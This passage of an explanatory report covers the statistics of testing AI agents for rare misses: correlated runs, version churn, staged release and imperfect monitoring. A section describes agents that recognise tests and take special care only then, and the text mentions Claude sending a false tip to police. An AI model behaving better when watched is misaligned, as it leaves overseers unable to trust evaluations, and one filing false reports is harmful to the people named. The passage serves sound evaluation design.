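With a correlation of 0.5, the 30,000 runs provide about as much evidence as 594 independent ones. If the agent never misses, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 0.5%, rather than the 0.01% it would be if all the runs were independent. The tasks may also resemble one another, especially if one model wrote them all, and any resemblance would reduce the effective number of runs further. More runs of the same tasks help measure the agent's consistency, but only new tasks add much evidence about new hazards.

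A test of one version is also weak evidence about the next. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes MIT researcher Bryan Reimer, who warns that this limits what Waymo's mileage can show. Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so the cars that drove many of those miles may differ from today's. A developer that released a new version every month would need about 1,000 new hazards a day to show that each version had a miss rate below 1 in 10,000.

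Rerunning the old tests on a new version takes much less work and will often expose a fault that the update introduced. But if the developer has used those tests to improve the agent, a perfect score no longer supports the 3/n limit. New tests can also mislead if the developer keeps trying versions until one passes. Suppose 20 versions each have a true miss rate of 1 in 10,000, and each is tested on 30,000 new hazards. Each has a 5% chance of passing with no misses, so there is a 64% chance that at least one passes by luck. The developer should therefore reserve some cases for the final version and use them only once.

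### Agents that recognise a test

The rule of three assumes that an agent behaves in a test as it does in use. Suppose an agent recognises 99% of 30,000 tests as tests and takes special care in those. Only the other 300 provide evidence about its normal behaviour, so the upper limit on its miss rate is about 1% instead of 0.01%. If it recognises every test, a perfect score shows only that it can avoid the hazards when it is careful.

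Evidence on how much this matters is mixed. The agents that Hsu and Arnesen tested behaved substantially better when they learned what an evaluation measured, but not when they learned only that it was an evaluation. A planted file called "do not delete" makes its purpose obvious, so an agent's success with it may be a poor guide to how the agent treats ordinary files. The agents in the study also did worse in evaluations than in comparable real use, so tests can underestimate an agent's performance as well as overestimate it.

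A developer can measure how much a result depends on the agent knowing what is being tested by running the same cases with and without a sentence that explains it. If that sentence cuts the miss rate from 2% to 0.5%, the agent can avoid most of the misses when it knows the test's purpose, so its score will depend on whether it guesses that purpose. Tests built from real work are harder to recognise, particularly if the developer changes only the detail that makes the case hazardous. But an agent may still recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

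### Releasing in stages

Before releasing a new version of an agent, a company can run it in the background while a person or an older version stays in control. This puts nobody at extra risk, but it does not show what its actions would have led to. The company can then release the new version to a few users and expand only if nothing goes wrong. This tests the agent in real conditions, which no simulator fully reproduces, and limits how many people an unexpected fault affects.

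Staged release does not reduce the number of hazards needed. If each car meets one hazard a day, 100 cars would take 300 days to meet 30,000, while 10,000 cars would take three. If the true miss rate were 1 in 10,000, the cars would miss three hazards on average while the company gathered this evidence.

The rule of three can still limit the risk at each stage. After 300 hazards without a miss in testing, the upper limit on the miss rate is 1%. At that rate, a first stage of 100 hazards would produce about one miss on average. If the agent misses none, the company has 400 clean cases, which justifies a stage of 133. As long as there are no misses, the total can grow by a third each time, reaching 30,000 after about 16 stages. One miss per stage is acceptable for a badly named folder but not for a child in the road, so the company needs far more evidence before the first stage when hazards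 are serious. It would also have to start again, or at least go back several stages, after a major update.

These estimates assume that monitoring detects every miss. A miss that causes no harm may leave no record, and Anthropic took more than ten weeks to discover the false tip that Claude sent to the police. If monitoring detects only half of all misses, the upper limit on the miss rate after n hazards with no detected miss is 6/n instead of 3/n. A company can estimate its detection rate by planting a few harmless imitation hazards and checking whether its monitoring records the agent's response.

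A gradual return also provides little protection if the early stages contain few of the relevant hazards. Sataua reports that Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 and brought them back gradually from late July, but its cars entered another closure in November. The useful measure of progress on that fault was the number of unplanned closures the cars had handled correctly, and weeks of driving on open freeways would have added almost nothing to that number.
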